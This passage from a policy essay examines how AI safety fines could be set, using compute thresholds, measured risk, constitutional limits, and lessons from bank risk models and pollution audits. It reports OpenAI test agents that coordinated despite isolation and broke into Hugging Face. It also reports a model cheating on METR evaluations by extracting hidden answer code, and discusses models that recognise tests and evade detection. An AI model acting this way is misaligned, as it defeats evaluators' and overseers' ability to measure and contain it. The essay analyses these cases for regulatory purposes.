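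A developer can also spend less on training and let the model use more compute each time it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace a 100-fold increase in training compute. A developer could then train a model for $5 million instead of $500 million and lower its maximum fine from $50 million to $500,000. Maldonado makes the same criticism of coverage thresholds in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, since they can put equally capable models under different rules.

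Whether the price of long answers prevents harm depends on how many a criminal needs. Suppose an ordinary answer costs one cent and a long one costs 100 to 1,000 times as much, or $1 to $10. That price would probably deter a fraudster who wants to send a million personalised messages, but it would not deter someone who needs a single good answer about a hospital's network.

Specialised biology models are cheap to train even without these methods. President Biden's executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. At the prices used here, that much compute costs about $139,000, so the maximum fine would be $13,900. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, so its maximum fine would be roughly $140,000.

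It is unclear how dangerous such models are. Biologists build them mainly for research and medicine, and anyone who wanted to misuse one would still need a laboratory and the skill to work in it. But on any plausible estimate, the danger is not proportional to the compute used in training. Nearly all of the compute used to train a general model goes to abilities unrelated to biology, such as writing essays or doing accounts, which a protein model doesn't need.

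### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are models that take actions on a computer by themselves. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the test involved about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

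The harm depended heavily on how OpenAI ran the test. If containment had worked, the agents could not have reached another company's systems, however capable they were. A single agent would have had less time and fewer chances to find a way in than hundreds working together. The damage also depended on what the agents could read or change once inside.

A maximum fine based on training cost would not have depended on any of this. If the model had cost $500 million to train, a cap of 10 per cent would have set the maximum fine at $50 million whether OpenAI ran one agent in a sealed environment or 1,200 in one they could escape. The compute that the agents used during the test would not have counted, because running a model is not part of training it. If another developer made the same mistakes with a model that cost $8 million to train, and its agents did the same damage, its maximum fine would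 be $800,000.

Capability still mattered, because weaker agents might have escaped and then failed to break into anything. OpenAI is also one of the world's largest buyers of compute, and in that sense the case fits the general pattern that the biggest spenders build the models that can do the most damage. But the violation in a case like this would be poor containment, and the added risk came from combining it with capable agents. Training cost roughly measures the agents' capability but not how well they were contained.

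### When a fine is unconstitutionally large

If training cost is only weakly linked to harm, penalties based on it could also be challenged in court as excessive. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that this ban applies to the states too.

The leading case is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, although the law requires travellers to report sums above $10,000. The government wanted to keep all of it. The Court held, five to four, that this would be unconstitutional because a punitive forfeiture must not be grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. The money was lawful, and Bajakajian was taking it abroad to repay a debt. His failure to report it deprived the government of information but did little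 other harm.

Many duties in AI safety laws are also duties to report or publish something. Suppose Developer A files a routine report a week late and a state asks for the full 10 per cent of training cost, or $50 million. The developer could argue, much as Bajakajian did, that the sum reflects the amount of money involved rather than the seriousness of the offence. The harm-or-threat trigger in SB 1047 and the Massachusetts bill would prevent the most extreme cases. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which apparently lacked that trigger, would have been more vulnerable to this argument.

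California's Supreme Court applied *Bajakajian* to a civil penalty in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005). The company had given away cigarettes at six public events. The trial court counted each of the 14,834 people who received them as a separate violation, at up to $1,000 each, and imposed a penalty of about $14.8 million. The Supreme Court sent the case back to reconsider whether that was excessive. It told courts to weigh the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the defendant's ability to pay.

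Training cost is an imperfect guide to a developer's ability to pay. It is no guide to culpability, and the evidence above suggests that it is a poor guide to harm. A state that wanted a large fine would therefore need other evidence of how dangerous the violation was. Prosecutors would then lose part of the formula's main attraction, which was that they would not have to put a number on risk. They would probably not need a precise number, because a fine is unconstitutional only if it is grossly disproportional. *Bajakajian* also leaves judgements about the right punishment to the legislature in the first instance.

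The constitutional limit can only lower penalties. A court can reduce Developer A's $50 million fine for a harmless mistake, but it cannot raise Developer B's maximum above $800,000, even if B's violation added $200 million of expected harm.

The US Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects companies, although California's Supreme Court has applied it to one. Neither *Bajakajian* nor *R.J. Reynolds* concerned a violation that had hurt nobody but slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe. A developer fined for such a violation would argue that it had done no harm, and the state would reply that the danger itself made the offence grave. If a court counted only harm that had already happened, a large fine for added risk could be as vulnerable as one based on training cost.

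## Can AI risk be measured and proved well enough to set a fine?

To fine a developer according to risk, a state has to convert something it can observe, such as a test score, into a sum of money. Someone has to measure what the model can do, estimate how often people will misuse it or it will malfunction, and allow for its safeguards. They then have to estimate the resulting damage and put a monetary value on it. An error at any step carries through to the fine.

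### Putting a price on ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) goes through most of these steps for nine kinds of cyberattack. Its fullest example covers the use of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) by criminal gangs of about ten people against companies with 75 to 250 employees.

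The researchers start from a world in which AI gives criminals no useful help, and multiply four quantities:

gangs × attacks per gang per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

= 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

The 6.4 per cent chance of success is a product of estimates for each stage of an attack, such as breaking in and spreading through the network. The damage consists of about $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 in ransom. The researchers reach the ransom figure by assuming that 30 per cent of victims pay an average of $550,000.

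To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each quantity would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve a given task. Because the experts had time for only one kind of attack, the researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to simulate the answers of five experts. The table shows the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware with the AI of late 2025. According to these estimates, there is a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below the low figure and a 5 per cent chance that it is above the high one.

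| | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $1.8 million | 7 |
| Total damage per year | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

The most likely total is about $103 million, almost the same as the estimate without AI, but the average must be higher because the range extends so far above that figure. The real experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

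Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They think the figures are more useful for comparing risks and that publishing them lets experts pinpoint where they disagree.

### What a test score shows

Capability is the easiest of these to test, but the result can depend heavily on how the testers score it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

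| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. If a fine were proportional to the time horizon, OpenAI would owe more than 23 times as much if cheating were counted as success rather than failure. How a regulator should count cheating probably depends on the danger it is concerned about. A model that finds a hole in the test environment has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at finding holes, which matters if the concern is hacking.

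Better tests would help, but building long tasks and timing people on them takes a lot of work. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its collection that take eight hours or more, and that it used estimated times for the rest.

Despite the uncertain figures, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A rough comparison may therefore be possible even without a precise measurement.

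### From ability to harm

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a benchmark score to the number or success of real attacks, so they relied on experts' judgement. Controlled trials can supply some of the missing evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, while the others could use only the internet.

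Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). So AI may have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The same kind of model beats experts on several biology benchmarks, so a high benchmark score doesn't show how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory.

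Suppose beginners without AI have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion epidemic, which is an expected harm of $10 million a year. A model that made such an epidemic 1.4 times as likely would add $4 million. At the two ends of the interval, it would add about $16 million or prevent $2.6 million. The 1 in 100,000 figure is a guess that nobody can check against experience.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results may understate what newer models can do. Because a trial takes months to run and publish, a court would often have to judge a new model on evidence about an old one.

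The chance of a malfunction, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, is even harder to estimate because there are few past cases to count. A developer can test how often its agents break rules, but models may behave differently when they recognise a test. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. If later models misbehaved much less in tests, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A lower rate of misbehaviour in tests could therefore indicate either lower or higher risk.

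### Safeguards, damage and money

The ransomware estimates leave out safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that criminals can use all of the AI's abilities, because determined people can currently get past most restrictions. They suggest that a later version could multiply the risk estimate by the chance that a criminal gets access. If a developer had illegally switched off a filter, the fine would depend largely on that chance, which the current estimates don't include.

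Testers can measure how often a filter fails, but the result depends on how persistent they are. Suppose they get past it in 30 of 100 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the filter stops most casual users, but a criminal who tries ten times has a 97 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

Estimates of damage are best for common crimes because victims, insurers and security companies keep records. Even so, Murray and colleagues collected figures for the average ransom across companies of all sizes that ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million. There are no comparable records for AI-assisted catastrophes. The researchers suspect that much of the expected damage comes from rare, very destructive attacks, which experts find hard to estimate.

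They count only economic losses, although a cyberattack on a hospital can kill people. Including deaths would require putting a dollar value on a life. At $10 million per life, for example, an attack that killed 50 people would do $500 million of harm on top of the economic losses. A legislature could write the value into the statute so that lawyers don't have to argue about it in every case.

### From total damage to one violation

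The ransomware estimate covers the total damage from a certain kind of gang, regardless of which AI model the gangs use or whether anyone broke a safety law. A fine for added risk must be based on the much smaller share of that damage that one developer's violation causes.

Suppose AI raises yearly ransomware damage from $100 million to $150 million. Gangs use one developer's model for 40 per cent of the extra $50 million, or $20 million. The developer illegally removed a filter that would have stopped half of that, so the added risk is $10 million. Now suppose experts overestimate the $150 million total by 20 per cent, at $180 million. The estimated increase is then $80 million and the estimated added risk is $16 million. If they underestimate the total by 20 per cent, at $120 million, the estimated added risk is $4 million. A 20 per cent error in the total causes a 60 per cent error in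 the added risk, because the $30 million error is 60 per cent of the actual $50 million increase.

Investigators could avoid some of this by testing the model with and without the filter and estimating the difference directly. They would still have to judge how much that difference matters outside the laboratory.

### How accurate the estimate has to be

All of this rules out calculating an ideal fine with any confidence. But a fine can change what a company does without being exactly right. Let m be the measured added risk. Under the h/p rule, the developer expects to pay m, so it obeys the law as long as

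m > s, where s is its saving from the violation.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True added risk (h) | $20 million | $200 million |
| Saving from skipping the test (s) | $10 million | $2 million |
| Measured risk below which the fine stops deterring | $10 million | $2 million |
| The same, as a share of the true value | 50% | 1% |
| Fine at that point, with 25% detection | $40 million | $8 million |

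A regulator could underestimate the risk from Developer B's violation by 99 per cent before skipping the test became worthwhile for B. B, which is worth $50 million, could also afford the resulting fine of $8 million. The regulator's estimate for Developer A has to be much more accurate.

The low estimate in the ransomware example was about a twelfth of the most likely one. If a regulator underestimated both developers' added risk by the same factor, it would measure about $1.7 million for A and $17 million for B, so A would skip its test and B would run it.

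A mistake about A also costs society less. If A skips its test, it saves $10 million and causes $20 million of expected harm, for a net loss of $10 million, compared with $198 million if B skips its test. The h/p rule still works despite the largest errors when the harm far exceeds the saving, and those are the violations that most need deterring.

The regulator also has to estimate p, which is difficult because undetected violations aren't recorded. Suppose it believes that it catches 25 per cent of skipped tests but really catches 10 per cent. A's fine would be $80 million if the risk estimate were perfect, but A would expect to pay only $8 million and would skip the test. B would run the test, because a 10 per cent chance of losing all of its $50 million is an expected loss of $5 million.

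These margins protect against estimates that are too low, but not against dangers nobody has thought of, because the fine is zero if the regulator estimates the added risk at zero. Murray and colleagues say their method cannot cover entirely new kinds of attack.

### What overestimates cost

An overestimate of the risk can cost developers money because they can't always be sure of obeying the law. Duties can be vague and employees make mistakes. Suppose Developer A means to run its test but has an 8 per cent chance of breaking the rules by accident, and so a 2 per cent chance of paying a fine. With the correct fine of $80 million, it would spend up to $1.6 million on extra checks to prevent the mistake, which equals the expected harm (8 per cent of $20 million). If the regulator overestimated the risk tenfold, the fine would be $800 million and A would spend up to $16 million to prevent the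 same $1.6 million of expected harm. It might also delay a useful product for further legal review.

An overestimate would change very little for Developer B. The correct fine of $800 million is already 16 times what B is worth, so B would lose no more from a larger one.

Overestimates can also weaken enforcement. A judge who thinks a fine is far too large may avoid imposing it or, in an extreme case, find it unconstitutional. If an agency produces a few implausible figures, courts would be less likely to accept its good ones.

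### Sorting violations into tiers

A statute could avoid pricing every violation by sorting violations into a few groups. Koessler and colleagues describe how organisations in other fields put likelihood and severity into ranges, such as a 1 to 5 per cent chance of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, and combine the two in a grid called a risk matrix. An AI law could use a simpler version:

| Measured added risk | Fine |
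|---|---|
| Below $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 million to $100 million | $60 million |
| Above $100 million | $400 million |

Developer A's violation, with an added risk of $20 million, belongs in the middle tier. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, A expects to pay $15 million, more than it saves. The regulator could now underestimate A's risk almost twentyfold and still deter A, compared with twofold under the h/p rule. If the regulator put Developer B in the middle tier instead of the top one, B would pay the same amount, because it could pay only $50 million of either fine.

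This tolerance means some developers pay too much. A violation that adds $1.5 million of risk would bring a $60 million fine, ten times what the h/p rule would set. Small errors near a boundary can also change the fine a lot. The fine jumps by $340 million between $99 million and $101 million of added risk, and lawyers would put most of their effort into cases close to the boundary.

Ranking is easier than pricing partly because some errors affect every violation equally. If experts put the cost of recovering from ransomware three times too high, all violations that make ransomware easier will look too serious, but their order won't change much. This doesn't help a regulator compare ransomware with biological weapons, because the errors in those two estimates have different causes. Experts can also get a ranking wrong. The simulated experts in the ransomware study sometimes expected less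 harm from a more capable AI system, even though it could do everything the less capable one could and also solve harder tasks.

A legislature could also use risk estimates to sort violations into penalty tiers in advance. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach to decisions about releasing models, using risk estimates to help choose which capabilities call for extra safeguards and then judging individual models mainly by their capabilities. The legislature could put removing a cyberattack filter in the top tier and filing a report late in the bottom one. A court would then have to decide only whether the developer removed the filter. However, removing the filter from a weak model would bring the same fine as removing it from a strong one.

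### Who has to prove the risk

The government normally has to prove its case for a civil penalty. In American civil courts, the usual standard is that a fact is more likely true than not, which is much easier to meet than the criminal standard. The government would have to show that the violation probably raised the chance of a catastrophe by a certain amount, but not that a catastrophe was likely.

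In one way, this standard is easier to meet than the usual scientific one. The main result of the biology trial was not statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task. A jury that trusted their method could find it more likely than not that AI helps, but could not use the same trial to find that AI probably doubles the chance of success.

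The standard could also produce fines below the expected harm. Suppose the simulated experts' ransomware estimates, which range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median is then about $124 million, but the average is about $450 million because a few very large values raise it. The h/p rule uses the average, while a court that asked how much damage was more likely than not would use the median. A statute could prevent this by telling courts to use the average, but the fine would then depend on the extreme values that experts find hardest to estimate.

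Federal judges must also exclude expert testimony that is not based on reliable methods. A developer's lawyers could quote Murray and colleagues' warning against using their figures for decisions. The state would have a better chance with a narrow claim, such as that the model refused dangerous questions before the developer removed a filter and answered them afterward.

When a developer skips a required test, the best evidence of the risk may be missing. Investigators could run the test later if the developer kept that version of the model. Otherwise, a statute could presume that the violation belongs in a high tier unless the developer proves otherwise. This would put the burden of proof on the party that has the model and the records, and companies would gain less from deliberately avoiding measurement.

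Voluntary outside tests may not supply the evidence a regulator needs. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator that expected to go to court would need the legal power to demand access and to use what it found.

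### Federal fines after *Jarkesy*

The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require the Attorney General to sue in court, so *SEC v. Jarkesy* matters more for a future federal agency that wanted to impose fines itself. Such an agency could employ specialists who regularly compare risk models, while a jury would probably be seeing one for the first time. But *Jarkesy* gave defendants a right to a jury when the SEC seeks fines for securities fraud, partly because securities fraud closely resembles the fraud claims that courts have long heard.

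The right to a jury trial has an exception for what the Court calls public rights. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court had previously applied this exception to statutory duties unlike any traditional claim. Different duties in the same AI law might therefore need different procedures. Misleading the public about a model's dangers looks a lot like fraud, so an agency would probably need a jury. Failing to publish a safety framework has no obvious traditional equivalent, so the agency would have a better chance of deciding the case itself. Skipping a safety test is harder to classify, because a developer could compare it to negligence.

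An agency can avoid the problem by issuing non-binding orders, as the Federal Communications Commission does. The Court accepted those orders because the Commission cannot collect the money itself, add interest or hold an unpaid order against the company. If the company does not pay, the Justice Department has to sue, and the law firm FBT Gibbons points out that the department then has the burden of proof.

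An AI agency that used this procedure could publish a detailed estimate of the added risk, but the Justice Department would have to prove the case from the beginning. The department might also decide not to sue because it was short of staff or had other priorities. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could let an agency bring its own lawsuits, or let companies choose between a hearing at the agency and a trial in court.

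A jury might not have to agree on a figure for the risk. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a judge may set the amount of a civil penalty after a jury has found a violation. If a federal statute set a fixed maximum fine and used risk only to guide the amount below it, the judge could weigh the risk estimates. If the statute allowed the highest fines only for violations that created a material risk, as California's July 2025 draft did, the government would probably have to prove to the jury that the risk existed.

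## What firms do when their own risk measurements cost them money

AI developers run most of the safety tests on their own models. A regulator that based fines on measured risk would therefore depend heavily on numbers from the companies it was fining, and a company would owe less if its tests found less risk. The company could get that result without lying. Its testers could try ten ways around a filter instead of a hundred, or choose an easier benchmark, or the company could decide not to study a danger at all.

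Under the h/p rule, Developer A would owe $80 million for skipping its test. If the developer could halve the estimate of added risk, from $20 million to $10 million, the fine would fall to $40 million and no longer deter it. Banks have faced a similar temptation for almost twenty years, and economists have measured how they responded.

### How banks came to measure their own risk

A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators give riskier assets higher risk weights, and a higher weight means the bank needs more capital. If the capital requirement is 8 per cent, a €1 million loan needs €80,000 of capital at a weight of 100 per cent and €40,000 at a weight of 50 per cent. Capital usually costs a bank more than borrowed money, so banks prefer low weights.

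The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors and central banks, writes the international standards for bank capital. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few groups with fixed weights that determined how much capital a bank needed. A loan to a shaky company needed as much capital as a loan to a sound one but earned more interest, so the rule encouraged banks to lend to shaky companies. The second agreement, which took effect in 2007, let banks calculate the weights with their own models if a supervisor approved them. The main input was the borrower's probability of default, the chance that it would fail to repay within the next year. The higher the probability, the more capital the bank needed. Like a risk-based fine, the rule was meant to charge companies more for creating more danger.

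### Two estimates for the same borrower

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied loans from 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of the banks, which made about half of the loans, applied to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank could have some loans under the new rules and others under the old fixed weights. The bank reported a probability of default for both, but the number affected its capital only for loans under the new rules.

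Suppose a company has borrowed from two of these banks, one that has moved its loan to the new rules and one that is waiting for approval. Both have to estimate the same probability of default, because under most German loan contracts a default on one loan puts the borrower in default on all of them. Behn and colleagues found that, for the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. For a typical borrower, this lowered the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

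The estimates also turned out to be too low. If the banks had used actual default rates for the loans under their own models, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 per cent.

The gap was widest where banks gained most from it, which honest mistakes alone would not explain. Banks that were short of capital reported lower probabilities than other banks for the same borrower. Banks also charged more interest on loans under the new rules, which suggests they knew the loans were risky.

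Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks generally kept their existing estimate when a loan moved to the new rules, and the gap appeared in new loans. In 2010, for example, estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 1 percentage point more for loans made in the first year after the reform than for loans made the year before it. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. An AI developer's tests could get worse in the same way, without anyone at the company deciding to cheat.

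The banks understated risk despite close supervision. They had to use a model internally for three years before a supervisor would approve it, and then check it every year against actual defaults. Banks that estimated more of the inputs themselves understated risk by more. The understatement was smaller for the few borrowers with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with that rating.

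In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found a similar pattern in loans that several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially on large, risky and opaque loans. The danger from an AI model is surely harder for an outsider to judge than the risk of most company loans.

### Banks that were short of money

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied banks' trading in assets such as shares, bonds and currencies. Each bank reports a "value at risk", a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank whose figure is accurate should exceed it 0.63 times a quarter on average. The 16 large banks in the main sample exceeded theirs an average of 0.09 times a quarter in 2002–2006 and 1.52 times in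 2007–2009, during the financial crisis, although their average for the whole of 2002–2013 was 0.54, close to the expected rate.

The crisis surprised nearly everyone, so the researchers adjusted for how all banks did in each quarter and for each bank's usual record. When a bank's equity (its shareholders' money as a share of its assets) fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its reported value at risk 1.17 more times in the next quarter, an increase of over twice the average for the whole period. Taking bigger risks would not by itself explain this, because a bank that measured those risks accurately would have reported a higher value at risk and exceeded it no more often than before.

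Regulators scrutinise a bank more closely, and usually require it to hold more capital, if its losses exceed its own risk estimate five or more times in a year. The capital increase is largest at ten. Begley and colleagues found that banks just above the five-times threshold exceeded their estimates almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just below it. Once a bank has crossed the threshold, it has already incurred much of the penalty and has less to lose from exceeding its estimate again, which is the problem of marginal deterrence that Stigler described.

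A bank that is short of money has a reason to understate its risk, because doing so saves capital now and any penalty would come later, if at all. A startup that needs a successful release to attract its next investors would be in a similar position, and a fine two years away might not do much to deter it.

### The 72.5 per cent floor

The Basel Committee has since limited how much banks can gain from their own models. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) describes an exercise in which the Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. The differences between their assessments would have moved a 10 per cent capital ratio by less than one percentage point for 22 of the banks, but by as much as two points for the most extreme. In actual mortgage portfolios, average risk weights ranged from 5 to 80 per cent, although some of that range reflected real differences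 between borrowers.

Supervisors also tried checking the models more thoroughly. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed the models of the banks it supervises and made more than 5,000 findings. The review added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets (assets multiplied by their risk weights), an increase of about 12 per cent for the models reviewed, but large differences between banks remained.

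The committee's answer, agreed in 2017, was a floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets must now be at least 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give:

risk-weighted assets = max(M, 0.725 × S)

where M is the total from the methods that the bank has approval to use, including its own models, and S is the total from the standard weights. In the committee's example, M is 76 and S is 140.

| | Bank's own models | With the floor | Standard weights |
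|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | 76 | 101.5 | 140 |
| Capital needed at 8% | 6.1 | 8.1 | 11.2 |

This bank would gain nothing by lowering its own estimate from 76 to 60, because the floor would still apply. But a bank with an honest estimate of 140 could reduce its capital requirement by more than a quarter by understating its risk. The floor limits what a bank can gain from a low estimate, but supervisors still have to look for understatement above it.

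The floor also penalises some banks that measure honestly, because a bank whose loans really are much safer than average has to hold capital against risk that isn't there. European banks have asked for changes to the rule, including a lower percentage. Arnal and Lannoo argue against weakening it, partly because they see no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending in the euro area.

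According to the Basel Committee (2025), the floor was in effect in around 80 per cent of its 27 member jurisdictions. The EU is phasing in the floor, which will reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that American regulators went further in March, proposing to replace approaches based on internal models with standardised ones for banks with at least $700 billion in assets. Arnal and Lannoo add that banks could still use their own models for market risk.

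### From capital to fines

A capital requirement differs from a fine because the bank keeps the money and has to meet the requirement every day, even if it has broken no rule. An AI developer would owe a risk-based fine only if it broke the law and the state found out.

A law-abiding developer therefore has less reason to understate its risk than a bank does. Suppose Developer A means to obey the law but has a 2 per cent chance of paying a fine for an accidental violation. Cutting its risk estimate from $20 million to $10 million would save it $40 million if it were fined, but only $0.8 million on average. Once A knows that it has broken the law and that investigators are coming, the lower estimate could save it the full $40 million. A regulator should therefore be most suspicious of estimates that a developer makes after a violation.

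If A understated its risk by as much as the German banks did, the fine would still deter it, though not by much.

| | Fine for Developer A | Expected fine at 25% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Honest estimate | $80 million | $20 million |
| 22 to 29% too low, as in the same-borrower comparison | $57 million to $62 million | $14 million to $16 million |
| 43% too low, as in the comparison with actual defaults | $45 million | $11 million |
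| Saving from skipping the test | | $10 million |

If capital had to rise by 76 per cent, the original amount was 43 per cent below what was needed. The last comparison treats that shortfall in capital as a shortfall in measured risk, which is only roughly right. More importantly, supervisors could check the banks' estimates against thousands of actual defaults, whereas a developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand will probably never be proved wrong. A developer could therefore understate the risk by far more than the banks did.

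### Cars that recognised the test

A company that knows exactly how regulators will test its product can rig the product to pass, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that the cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. An AI developer could do something similar by training a model on questions from a safety test. A model may also recognise a test even if nobody intended it to, so a good result on a familiar test is weaker evidence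 of safety than it seems. Inspectors would learn more from tests that the developer hasn't seen.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Outside audits do not help much if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have an independent audit every year, but the plants hired the auditors themselves. Some auditors charged less than the cost of taking and analysing the required samples, so they probably invented at least some of the readings.

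Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit, and randomly chose half of them for a new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
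- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- Engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings wrongly put a plant within the legal limit. The problem was worse for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particulate limit when 59 per cent did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system made auditors 80 per cent less likely to wrongly report a plant as within the limit.

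Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so dishonest individuals alone don't explain the old system's results. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants risked the most if auditors reported accurately. This is good evidence that penalties which rise with measured harm can change what companies do, provided that someone independent measures the harm.

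Because the researchers introduced all four parts together, nobody can be sure which mattered most. They have some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped by itself. 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the study, reports that Gujarat's 2015 audit rules adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks.

Many of the false readings in Gujarat were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Tiered fines should produce the same pattern. If the fine jumps from $60 million to $400 million at $100 million of added risk, many developers will submit estimates of $95 million.

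### Who should audit AI developers

Illinois will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. That could be much better than relying only on the developers' own tests, but Gujarat's old auditors were separate firms too. If a developer can choose its auditor and drop one that reports too much, the auditor has a reason to report less.

Registering auditors, as California's 2026 registry does, helps regulators track who is doing audits, but it is unlikely to be enough. Gujarat already required its auditors to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. Almost a third of the readings still falsely showed that plants met pollution limits, because hardly anyone checked them.

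Outside evaluations of AI currently depend on the developer's cooperation. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it knows that OpenAI can refuse it access to the next model.

A state could copy most of the Gujarat system. Developers would pay into a fund for evaluations, and an agency would randomly choose an evaluator qualified for the type of test, so that a cybersecurity team wouldn't assess a biology model. A second team would repeat one evaluation in five without notice. Developers would have to keep each version of a model so that the second team could test the same version, and the law would have to guarantee evaluators access to the models.

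Some of this would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat. Fewer organisations can evaluate the most advanced models than can sample a chimney, and several of them may already have worked for the developers. Giving more teams access to a model also makes it easier to steal. Paying for accuracy requires a right answer to compare results with. Two teams can test whether a filter stops 70 per cent of attacks, but not whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might both give a conventional figure.

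It would therefore make sense to pay evaluators only for accurate test results, and have the state publish its own method for converting those results into a dollar estimate of risk. The method might be crude, but a developer couldn't adjust it to suit one case.

Better audits would also reduce the fines needed for deterrence. If they raised the chance of detection from 25 to 50 per cent, the h/p rule would set Developer A's fine at $40 million instead of $80 million. The expected fine would still be $20 million.

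### Would companies stop admitting mistakes?

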